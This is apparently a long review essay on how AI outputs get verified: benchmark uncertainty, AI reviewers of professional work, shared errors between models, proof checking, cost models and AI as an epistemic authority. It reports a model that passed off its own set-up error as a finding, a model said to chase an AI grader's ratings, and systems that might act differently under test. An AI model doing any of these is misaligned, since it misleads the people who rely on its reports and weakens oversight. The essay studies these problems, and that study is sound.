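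Wang extends the result to any other AI system that judges answers without an answer key, however capable it is. This goes too far for questions that the judge can work out. A program can check a proposed factorization of RSA-896 without an answer key by multiplying the two factors, because their product is the same in every possible world. The theorem applies when the question and answer together don't determine whether the answer is correct, as when a system predicts whether a patient's cancer will return.

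Wang also reports that 65% of the subject rankings on MMLU are noise, but gets this figure by comparing differences in accuracy with the much larger uncertainty for calibration. On professional law, for example, the best model led by 4 points over 1,534 questions. Wang counts this lead as noise, although the paper's formula for accuracy gives a margin of about 2.3 points.

The paper's most useful result is probably that testers can reduce the uncertainty by choosing which confidence levels to sample, rather than taking questions at random. The uncertainty then falls to about √(error rate / m), which in the MMLU example is 0.3 points instead of 2.2. Testers of driverless cars do something similar when they stage difficult situations on a closed track instead of waiting for them to happen.

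### What the tests have to resemble

Every calculation in this section assumes that the tests resemble use. Suppose a system fails once in a million ordinary cases but once in a thousand cases of an unusual kind that makes up 1% of use and never appears in the tests. Three million trials without a failure would suggest a failure rate of at most one in a million, but the true rate in use would be about eleven times that. More trials of the same kind would only make the testers more confident in the wrong figure.

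Waymo's miles come from real use, but only in particular places. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on city roads it has mapped in advance. Waymo says that the cities in its data have no appreciable snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about how the cars would handle a winter in Minneapolis.

The miles are not fully independent either. Thousands of cars with the same software can all make the same mistake when a new situation arises, whereas human drivers mostly make separate mistakes. The assumption also fails if a system behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use.

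## Professional work without an answer key: review by people and by other AI systems

Failures in professional work are harder to recognize than a car crash. A weak legal argument or a misleading market report may do damage years later, and nobody may ever trace it back to the source. A proof-checking kernel can't check such work either, because no formal rules determine whether a report includes the right findings. Somebody has to read the work and judge it, and AI systems can now produce it much faster than people can read it.

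### Work that is mostly right

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested leading models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It grades the results by hand against the requirements it sets for its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model met the employee standard on any task.

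A score of 82% does not mean that 82% of the work is done. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best model scored 65% in an October round with slightly older models, and that Epoch would have rejected every output or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it. The models may also have earned their points on the easier requirements. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

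Some of the mistakes were hard to see. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The result looked plausible in the write-up, and a reader would have had to inspect the runs to discover that it came from an error in the set-up.

### How much of the output a person has to read

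A reviewer can't tell from an average score which parts of a document are wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how far an AI tool can narrow the search for errors in six tasks from regulated finance: extracting details from a fund's terms, screening names against a list, reconciling an account balance with a log of transactions, classifying clients under European investment rules, summarizing a long document, and comparing several documents.

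Ahuja ran four models on each task in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model was told only to do the task. In the "governed" set-up, it also had to cite a source passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document gave no support. The "verified" set-up added a second pass, in which the model checked its output against the source and corrected it. This produced 72 combinations of model, task and set-up, with 5,093 items to score. For four of the tasks, a script had set the correct values before generating the documents from them, so Ahuja had an answer key that an ordinary office would lack.

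In 57 of the 72 combinations, the tool got everything right on at least one case in one run, which is about what managers see at a demonstration. Only 32 also met a stricter standard of 99% accuracy over all cases, the same answer on every run, genuine citations, and confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones. One model did about as well as a coin toss at judging whether an account balanced and gave the correct discrepancy even less often, which a demonstration could easily have missed.

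Ahuja then calculated how much of the output a person would have to check to leave errors in at most 1% of items. The reviewer starts with the items the tool is least confident about and stops at a cut-off. Ahuja set the cut-off using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Share to review | Error limit held | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
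| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| The same, plus self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

With the plain tool, a reviewer has no reason to check one item before another, so Ahuja concludes that they must check everything. This is too strict, because the tool's measured accuracy can also justify leaving some items unchecked. At 96.2% accuracy, 1,000 items contain about 38 errors, and checking 740 items at random would catch about 28 errors and leave 10, which is the limit. Every model also extracted the fund details perfectly, so a firm might reasonably check only a sample of those. Confidence scores therefore save less work than the fall from 100% to 49% suggests.

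The confidence scores also distinguished correct from incorrect items fairly weakly. Their discrimination averaged 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and was 0.52 for summaries of real filings, one of the more open-ended tasks. The citations do not affect the 49%, because the reviewer chooses items by confidence. They probably make each check quicker, but Ahuja counted items and did not measure how long the checks took.

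Self-checking reduced the share to review only slightly and took more than twice as long as the plain set-up. By the paper's own count, self-checking broke the error limit in four combinations out of 20 and the governed set-up in three, though Ahuja calls self-checking the only set-up that broke it. A difference of one is no evidence that self-checking is worse. The 44% review share is still doubtful, because even a reviewer who knew in advance where the errors were would have had to go through 47% of the self-checked output to meet the limit. The cut-off was probably too lenient, so some of the apparent saving came from checking too little. Self-checking raised the share of genuine citations from 93% to 95% but did not make the answers more accurate.

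### What reviewers overlook

These figures assume that the reviewer catches every error in the items they check. With citations and confidence scores, 1,000 items contain about 52 errors, so the reviewer has to catch 42 to leave 10. If they miss a fifth of those 42, about 18 errors remain.

Fluent writing makes this more likely. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research in which people took fluency and confidence as signs that a text was credible, even when neither reflected its accuracy. This habit makes more sense with human work, because a careless report often reads carelessly, and an experienced editor uses the prose as a clue to where the problems are. A language model's sentences are equally smooth whether or not the facts are right, so editors lose that clue.

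Explanations can have the same effect. Osano (2026) points out in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, that a step-by-step explanation helps a student when it is correct but makes the error more persuasive when it is wrong.

Citations help only if someone reads the source and thinks about it. Ahuja counted a citation as genuine if the passage occurred in the document. But a genuine passage about last year's management fee does not support a claim about this year's. Karnatak and colleagues set a higher standard. Readers must be able to tell whether a source supports the specific claim, understand why the system selected it, and challenge the result.

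The research on fluency measures what people find credible, not how many errors an expert misses. A survey of 1,150 American workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab is slightly more relevant to the workplace. In it, 40% said they had received poor AI-generated work in the previous month that they or a colleague had to spend time redoing (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). Models have improved a lot since then, and the survey could count only the bad work that people noticed. But it does show that the sender often saves time while the recipient has to review the work.

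### When a second AI counts as an independent check

Another AI system can check the work first to reduce the load on human reviewers. How much this helps depends on whether the AI checker and the human reviewers miss the same errors.

Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 errors, and two checkers each miss 10% of them. The first leaves 100. If the second checker's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches 90 of those 100, and together they miss 1%. If it catches half, they miss 5%. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second catches none of the 100, and together they still miss 10%. The second checker's value therefore depends on how many of the errors missed by the first it catches, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. Similarly, two aircraft programs are safer than one only if they fail on different inputs.

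*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

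Using a checker from a different company helps only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend using a different measure of similarity. This is a reason to doubt that better models will make better checkers of one another.

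The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't estimate how often a second model would overlook an error. Some wrong answers are so tempting that people would also choose them more often than chance. The answer key can also be wrong. Ahuja found that one key wrongly treated a client as large enough to count as a professional investor. Two models had lost marks for the correct answer, and a third had looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. Even so, the agreement is much too high to assume that two models err independently.

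A larger panel may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on the same question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. Part of the shortfall may come from weak models outvoting strong ones, but much of it probably comes from shared errors. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote could not show which one.

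Shared errors also distort AI judges' grades. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, using each judge's own answers as the key. Each judge tended to give less accurate models too much credit, because it accepted wrong answers it shared with them. It graded more accurate models too harshly, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The extra credit was often especially large for models from the judge's own company.

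In Epoch's November test, models preferred their own output to human work that was better. They may have missed the flaws in their output rather than favored it for being their own. In the October round, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but the model still crammed far too much into a chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. A model that can't recognize clutter in a chart it is drawing will probably also miss it when judging charts.

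Training can make this worse. If developers reward a system for work that an AI grader rates highly, the remaining errors will tend to be those the grader fails to detect. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but such training would encourage that kind of behaviour. A grader used to train a system is a poor choice for checking that system afterwards, even if a different company made the grader.

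A second AI is a more independent check if it uses evidence beyond the text, which may be misleading. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies over 12 weeks. AI reviewers who read only the text of a study missed flaws that agents found by running its code and data. Similarly, a checker that opened the runs in Epoch's faulty pilot experiment could have found the missing answers and the small text budget, even if the same model had written the report.

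The best way to test whether a second checker adds anything is to plant known errors in realistic documents, see which ones the first checker misses, and count how many of those the second catches. The planted errors serve as a small answer key, and Wang's worst-case results suggest that it is hard to do without one.

### Filtering the work before experts read it

An AI checker can still be useful if an expert makes the final decision. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that produce many candidate proofs, very few of them valid. Rejecting a valid proof may lose a discovery, while passing an invalid one wastes an expert's time. One-sided verification therefore first limits the share of valid proofs the checker may reject, for example to 5%, and then tries to reject as many invalid ones as possible.

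Their method, OSVerify, relies on the idea that it is easier to judge one alleged error than to search a whole proof for errors. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts and usually splits each part again.
2. The model looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each part, with the full text always in view.
3. A second stage, the validator, considers each alleged error 16 times. Each time it decides whether the error is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof.
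4. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error received. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

On a set of research-level problems, one model's discrimination was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged particular errors.

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a simpler method, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times and the votes determine the verdict. Suppose an expert faces 1,000 proofs, 10 of them valid, and the checker is allowed to reject 5% of the valid ones. At the rates measured on problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, the expert's work would be as follows.

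| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs left to read | Proofs read for each valid one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 990 | 100 |
| Voting on the whole proof | 38.4% | 610 | 65 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 293 | 32 |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 103 | 12 |

The gains were smaller on the research-level problems, where the three methods rejected 35.9%, 58.0% and 62.3% of invalid proofs. On average across the tests, OSVerify left experts 46% fewer invalid proofs to read than voting did, and 57% fewer when it used the trained validator. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the scores of the proofs they tested it on. A threshold fixed in advance might reject more than 5% of the valid proofs in a new batch. On the other hand, they used fairly weak models, to imitate problems beyond a checker's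 ability.

They also tried OSVerify with stronger models on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. In each one, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. OSVerify also found a mistake in an earlier draft of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. People and 12 rounds of AI review had missed that mistake, so the 12 rounds were evidently less effective than 12 independent checks would have been. These results don't show how many other mistakes OSVerify missed, but they are good evidence that searching in a different way can find errors that repeated reading does not.

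One-sided verification is better suited to searching for rare successes than to approving everyday work. Even the trained version passed nearly 38% of the invalid research-level proofs, which is tolerable only because an expert reads whatever passes. A law firm usually has the opposite priority, because it can accept redoing a sound draft but not filing a bad one. It should therefore limit the share of bad drafts that get through, much as Ahuja limits the errors that remain after review.

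### The skill that reviewers need

Both approaches depend on people who can recognize mistakes. Osano argues that checking sometimes takes far less skill than doing the work, and sometimes nearly as much. A student can check an integral by differentiating the answer, but to check a mathematical model of an epidemic, the student has to judge whether its assumptions are reasonable, which is much of the difficulty of building one.

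People usually gain that judgment by doing the work themselves, including the routine parts. Osano warns that students who hand those parts to AI too early may never learn to review the rest. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, raise a similar concern about scientists who direct AI agents instead of doing the research themselves. Cleaning data and rebuilding other people's experiments is tedious, but many people think it helps researchers develop intuition.

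People had the same fear about calculators, and it mostly proved unfounded because schools shifted their attention from hand computation to number sense. Osano replies that calculators were safe partly because they could do so little. Students still had to build models and write proofs themselves, and calculators are reliable at arithmetic. Generative AI offers plausible answers at every level and does not reliably indicate which are wrong. Osano therefore recommends that students learn to construct something before delegating it, and delegate only what they can verify independently.

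This argument draws on research into how people learn rather than on a comparison of reviewers who delegated with reviewers who didn't. Osano leaves open whether construction has to come before reviewing or whether mathematicians have just always taught in that order. It may be possible to teach reviewing directly, for instance by having students look for planted errors. The danger seems much smaller for experienced professionals, who have already done the work for years. But a law firm that gives its junior lawyers' drafting to AI might not notice a problem for a long time, because the partners who review the drafts learned by writing their own.

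## How the cost of checking depends on opacity

A partner in a law firm may need hours to check a contract drafted by an AI system, while con-leche checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes. Nobody can follow how the AI systems produced either the contract or the proof, so opacity alone can't explain the difference. The seven cases also differ in who can check the output, how soon the truth is known, and how much remains unchecked afterwards.

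| Case | What people check | Who checks | Time or cost | Delay until ground truth | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | one formal proof | anyone with a rented server | 3 to 28 minutes of computing | none | why the argument works |
| Navier-Stokes | a formal proof, its statement and a paper | specialists, with kernels | two weeks to find mismatches in parts of the paper | none | most of the readable paper |
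| AlphaFold | one predicted structure | crystallographers | about $100,000 | months or years | most of 200 million predictions |
| Breast screening | results for patients | trial researchers | 106,000 women, nearly five years | two years or more | effect on deaths, later versions |
| Epic sepsis alarm | alarms against patient records | hospital researchers | staff time, thousands of hospital stays | hours or days | benefit to patients, other hospitals |
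| Driverless cars | crash rates | the developer and insurers | 275 million miles without a death | none, but deaths are rare | the death rate, driving in snow |
| Professional work | each document | experts in the field | up to a full reading | months, years or never | errors that reviewers miss |

The Navier-Stokes row describes OpenAI's proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

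### Where opacity raises the cost

A more opaque proof can be easier to check, as two claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis show. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that on the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo wrote it without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it after several kernels had accepted Alpöge's 17 million lines. The draft is far less opaque than the code, but people have to read it to check it.

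Even a certificate can take a lot of computation to check if it is large enough. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, describes a Lean library which confirms that the zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line up to a height of 100 million. Nobody had doubted this result, but building the library took over 240,000 hours of processor time, compared with about three and a half for the con-leche run on the full Riemann proof. The figures are not directly comparable, because building a library includes translating the code into proof terms, which con-leche did not have to do. But the library took longer because of its size, with 66 million lines of code excluding comments and blank lines.

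The first version of Epic's sepsis alarm was only a weighted sum, but checking it also took a lot of work. The weights don't show which patients have sepsis, so researchers needed the records of 38,455 hospital stays to learn how often the alarm was right.

Opacity does make checking take more work when assurance has to come from the process or from many trials. Engineers can sometimes prove that a simple railway signalling program never sends two trains onto the same track, because they can go through its rules. They can't do this for a driverless car's neural networks, so they need far more evidence from driving. Opaque systems also need more retesting after updates. If a programmer changes one function in a well-structured program, testers can often show that the rest is unaffected and retest only that function. Retraining a network can change any of its numbers, so testers can't safely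 assume that any of its behaviour is unchanged.

### A simple cost model

Suppose an organization gets N outputs a year from an AI system. Checking each one at a cost of c comes to N × c a year. Alternatively, it can validate the system at a cost of V, renew the validation every L years, and spend M a year on monitoring. This comes to V/L + M a year, however many outputs there are. Validation is therefore cheaper once

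N > (V/L + M) / c

Suppose a check costs $20 and the organization accepts at most one error in 10,000 outputs. By the rule of three, confirming that rate takes 30,000 error-free test cases, which cost $600,000 to check. Organizing the test costs another $400,000, so V is $1 million. If the validation lasts four years and monitoring costs $150,000 a year, the total cost is $400,000 a year, and the break-even point is 20,000 outputs a year.

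| Situation | Validation and monitoring per year | Break-even, outputs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $400,000 | 20,000 |
| At most one error in 100,000 | $1.75 million | 87,500 |
| Truth takes two years to appear | $650,000 | 32,500 |
| New version every year, fully retested | $1.15 million | 57,500 |
| New version every year, retested on stored cases | $475,000 | 23,750 |

A limit of one error in 100,000 requires 300,000 test cases. If the correct answers take two years to appear and the organization waits for them, it can use the system for only two of the four years. The last row assumes that a test on stored cases costs $100,000 and that the organization still runs a full validation every four years. MASAI's researchers planned to test updates on stored mammograms this way, and the example shows how much that can save.

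A long wait to learn whether outputs were correct is a bigger problem when the developer updates the system often. If the wait is two years and the developer replaces the system every year, each version is out of use before its validation is complete. Spending more money would not help, because it would not shorten the wait.

Certificates move the break-even point much further. If a certificate cut the cost of a check from $20 to ten cents, checking every output would be cheaper than validation up to 4 million outputs a year. Checking would also give better protection, because it can catch an error before anyone acts on it, while validation only limits how many errors to expect. If each error costs $50,000 and the system makes one in 10,000 outputs, errors add $5 to the cost of each unchecked output. Including that $5 raises the break-even point in the starting example from 20,000 outputs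 a year to about 26,700.

Sometimes checking takes more time than it can be expected to save. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model review drafts written by AI. The instructions gave 3 minutes as the time to look up a source and 10 hours as the time lost to an error that got through. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, switching near the break-even point. It corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed one, so errors got through because it had not looked up the relevant lines.

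The instructions in that experiment included the error rate. An office would have to measure it, and measuring a low rate takes many checked cases. As errors become rarer, individual checks are less often worthwhile, but the office has to check more cases to confirm that it can safely stop checking.

### Why unchecked output may spread

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI is lowering the cost of producing work much faster than the cost of verifying it. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is an expert's wage multiplied by the time until it's clear whether the result is correct, divided by the expert's experience, so faster computers don't reduce it.

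A firm automates a task when automation costs less than human labour, and can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a budget based on the task's value. The model predicts that more and more tasks will be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms may use AI for these tasks anyway, because they don't bear the full cost of the errors.

Suppose a check costs $100 and would catch an error that occurs 2% of the time. The error does $10,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $2,000 and its customers pay the rest. Skipping the check costs the firm $40 on average, so it saves money by not checking. But the average total damage is $200, so the check is worth doing. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make firms pay for more of the damage.

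They also expect fewer people to be able to check AI outputs, because firms that automate routine work hire and train fewer beginners. Experts who correct an AI system's work produce training data that helps automate their own jobs.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes the same imbalance in research. Writing a plausible paper used to take enough skill and time to keep out a lot of bad work. AI has removed much of that barrier, but every reader who wants to verify a paper still has to reconstruct its argument. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this, because paper mills can keep using cheap, unreliable systems as long as journals accept work that merely looks right.

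Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. If a blueprint takes an author ten hours and saves each of 20 readers one hour, it saves ten hours overall. It would make checking easier, much as a certificate does, but it could not settle whether the evidence is sound.

The checker's error rate also matters more as discoveries become rarer, as it does for a sepsis alarm at a hospital with few cases. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates candidates, keeps those a checker accepts, and trains on them. Suppose the checker accepts every valid candidate and 1% of the invalid ones. Once the easy discoveries run out and only one candidate in 1,000 is new and valid, with the rest invalid, the checker accepts about 10 invalid candidates for every real discovery.

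New results can also become harder to generate. NOVA assumes that the chance of generating a given result falls as a power of its difficulty rank. If that power is 2, finding twice as many results takes about four times as much generation. Generation has therefore become easy mainly for plausible output. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* puts OpenAI's reported spending on Navier-Stokes at $15 million, more than the several million dollars that an OpenAI researcher estimated. On either figure, finding the proof almost certainly cost far more than checking it with a kernel.

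### How AI makes some checks cheaper

The prediction that verification will fall behind depends largely on what Catalini and colleagues count as verification. Once people can turn a check into a measurable procedure, such as a software test, they count it as execution. Verification is then expensive partly by definition, because any check that becomes cheap no longer counts as verification. Catalini and colleagues do consider using AI to check AI, but warn that the two systems may share blind spots. That is a good reason to doubt a second language model, but not a proof-checking kernel, which works in a completely different way.

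Formalization has become much faster. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum, in *Beweisprüfer und KI*, that formalizing a one-page textbook proof takes several days or weeks, even when the computer already has all the definitions. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to produce a Lean proof to accompany OpenAI's 166-page Navier-Stokes paper, or about six minutes a page. The comparison leaves out the cost of computing, and parts of the Lean proof don't match the paper, but people would probably have needed years to formalize it.

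AI has also helped to improve the checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the work that led to con-leche. On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to write a program that would justify every step of every proof in set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work on each proof made it too slow. Breitner abandoned it and created con-leche, which comes with a single proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Con-leche's developers had to prove this only once, so each later check takes little computation.

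AI systems have become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, which led to a short spike in reported bugs in 2026. Finding these bugs makes checkers safer once developers fix them, but it could also help someone get a false proof accepted. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to.

AI also helps check proofs written for people. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours of Vakil posting it. An expert still has to check whether an alleged problem is real, but that is much less work than searching 940 pages for it.

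Even when formal checks take fewer resources, someone still has to decide whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) argues that no procedure can decide this in general. It recommends fixing the wording of a claim before testing it, having each tool formalize it independently, and treating ambiguous readings separately. In a small trial, the tools proved one reading of an ambiguous claim and refuted another, a difference that a single translation would have hidden.

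Sometimes the cheapest way to reduce errors is to use a stronger model rather than review a cheaper model's drafts. *Counting the Bandages* compared drafts by a cheaper model, followed by an AI review, with drafts by a stronger model alone. Neither method let an error through in 20 sets of documents, but the cheaper model with review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The lack of errors is weak evidence that either method is reliable, because 20 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

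### What less opacity would save

Interpretability researchers try to reduce opacity by working out what a network's internal numbers represent and how they produce its outputs. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission to use a system should not depend on this understanding. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains work, relying on exams, supervision, records of results and the power to withdraw a licence.

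Their alternative is "calibrated verification". An institution would authorize a system for only one use, and only if outsiders can check it, someone monitors it, a named party is responsible, affected people can appeal, and a procedure exists for withdrawing it. The limit to one use matters because an AI system's ability varies between similar tasks. In one experiment, consultants did better on many tasks with AI, but on one difficult task they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer with it.

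Checks could be formal, as in Lean, or empirical, as in a clinical trial. Decisions that affect people's rights would also need institutional checks, such as appeals. Failing any of the six requirements would block authorization. This standard is demanding. In Konrad and colleagues' own survey of five fields, including medicine and credit, each field received the lowest grade on at least one requirement. Medicine's weakness is monitoring. Only 62 of 692 FDA-approved AI devices (9%) had documents describing a prospective study after release.

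Konrad and colleagues also cite a "53-percentage-point gap" as evidence that understanding a system may not help people correct it. The figure comes from *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), in which Basu, Patel and colleagues gave language models 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 45% of the hazards. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether a case is hazardous. The probe's discrimination, a measure of how well it separates hazardous cases from the others, was 98.2%. The gap is the difference between these two percentages.

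The 53-point gap is the difference between the probe's discrimination (98.2%) and the model's sensitivity (45%), which measure different things. The model also flagged 16% of the harmless cases. At that false alarm rate, a probe with 98.2% discrimination must catch at least 88% of the hazards, so its sensitivity exceeds the model's by at least 43 points. But neither gap measures how many errors anyone can correct.

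Basu and colleagues separately tested whether they could correct the models' errors by changing their internal numbers during a run. The most useful method corrected 19 of Qwen's 79 missed hazards but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had detected, raising its sensitivity from 45% to 56%. At a lower strength, the same method corrected 5, while a random change corrected 7. On a second model, suppressing concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. These methods corrected errors poorly, though the results come from two small models and one kind of task.

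The probe supports interpretability more than it supports the case against it, because people don't need to correct a model if they can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A reviewer could read the cases the probe flags and skip most of the others. The confidence scores in Ahuja's tests had an average discrimination of only 0.63, so a good probe might save much more work than they would.

However, the 98.2% is probably too optimistic. Doctors had invented 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients, so a probe that could only tell invented cases from real ones would have a discrimination of about 83%. Training a probe also requires cases with known answers, so it doesn't avoid the work of finding those answers.

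Interpretability could be most valuable where more testing doesn't help. If a system can recognize a test and behave differently in ordinary use, even a million successful trials may reveal little about how it behaves outside testing. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside the system is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden aims. If interpretability could also show reliably which abilities an update had changed, testers could repeat only the relevant tests. In the cost model, this would have much the same effect as retesting on stored cases.

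Explaining a system's answer to its users may fail even if the explainer is honest and fully informed. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, treat explanation as a search. To explain a new idea, the explainer has to find a concept that the listener also knows and build from there. If the explainer knows R concepts, shares K of them with the listener, and tries the R concepts one at a time, the search takes R/(K + 1) attempts on average. With 1,000 concepts, that is 100 attempts if they share 9 and 10 if they share 99.

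The explainer doesn't know how many concepts they share, and each failed attempt suggests they share fewer. Suppose they are equally likely to share 99 concepts or none. Each attempt takes a minute, and a successful explanation is worth 30 minutes to them. After seven failures, another attempt is worth less than the minute it takes, so stopping is rational. If they share 99 concepts, they will still give up without finding one about 48% of the time.

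A good teacher would do better by first asking what the listener knows, which the model doesn't allow. But Truong and colleagues are right that explanation takes time and can fail without anyone being at fault. They conclude that people may then have to trust the system, but their model leaves out other ways to check the answer. For example, mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof without having to trust Claude, before anyone could explain the proof to them.

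## Whether an opaque system can be an epistemic authority

If nobody can check an output before someone has to act on it, the user must decide whether to believe it solely because the system produced it. Patients make the same decision about doctors. Most can't follow the reasoning behind a diagnosis and accept it because the doctor is much better placed to know. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an epistemic authority in this sense, and about what its users should do with their own opinions if it can.

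### Does an authority have to understand anything?

On the standard view, an epistemic authority knows or understands much more about a subject than the people who defer to it. That seems to exclude AI systems, because knowing something requires believing it, and a program may not believe anything. Yet people consult these systems much as they consult experts. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) summarizes three responses that the philosopher Rico Hauswald considers: denying that the systems are authorities, accepting that they have beliefs, or changing the definition of authority.

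Hauswald redefines deference. On his account, people defer to a system when they take its outputs as signs that certain claims are true, and the signs are strong enough for them to believe those claims. The system needs no beliefs, but its outputs must be reliably connected to the truth.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this counts far too many things as authorities. The rings of a tree are a reliable sign of its age, so they would be an authority on it. Jäger's definition requires an authority to be able and prepared to help someone reach a goal. This excludes the tree more easily, but whether it excludes a system that people built to answer questions is less clear. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI is a new kind of case, and that the same thing could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

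Mizrahi gives two arguments against treating language models as authorities. The first is that they are "bullshit machines", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of producing speech without concern for whether it is true. This argument is weak, because a thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and people find out whether it is reliable by testing it. The second is that language models can't take responsibility for their outputs, which is close to Koskinen's view that only accountable agents can be trusted. This is a good reason to make a person answerable for how a hospital uses a machine's output, but it doesn't show that the output is a poor reason for belief.

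Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can be experts. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and character of the knower, and argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. According to *New Publication*, a summary by their colleagues at the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, AI can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. On the paper's view, a person and an AI system can form a hybrid that is both an expert and an authority if the person successfully makes the system part of their own thinking.

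Experiments can partly test this proposal by comparing a doctor who uses a system with the system alone. If the doctor and system together make more mistakes, it would be odd to tell patients to defer to the pair but not to the system.

Some writers conclude that laypeople may trust experts and neural networks in the same way, because an expert's mind is as opaque to them as a neural network. Boisseau (2026) rejects this conclusion in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*. Majszak and Sartori reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not that they are experts.

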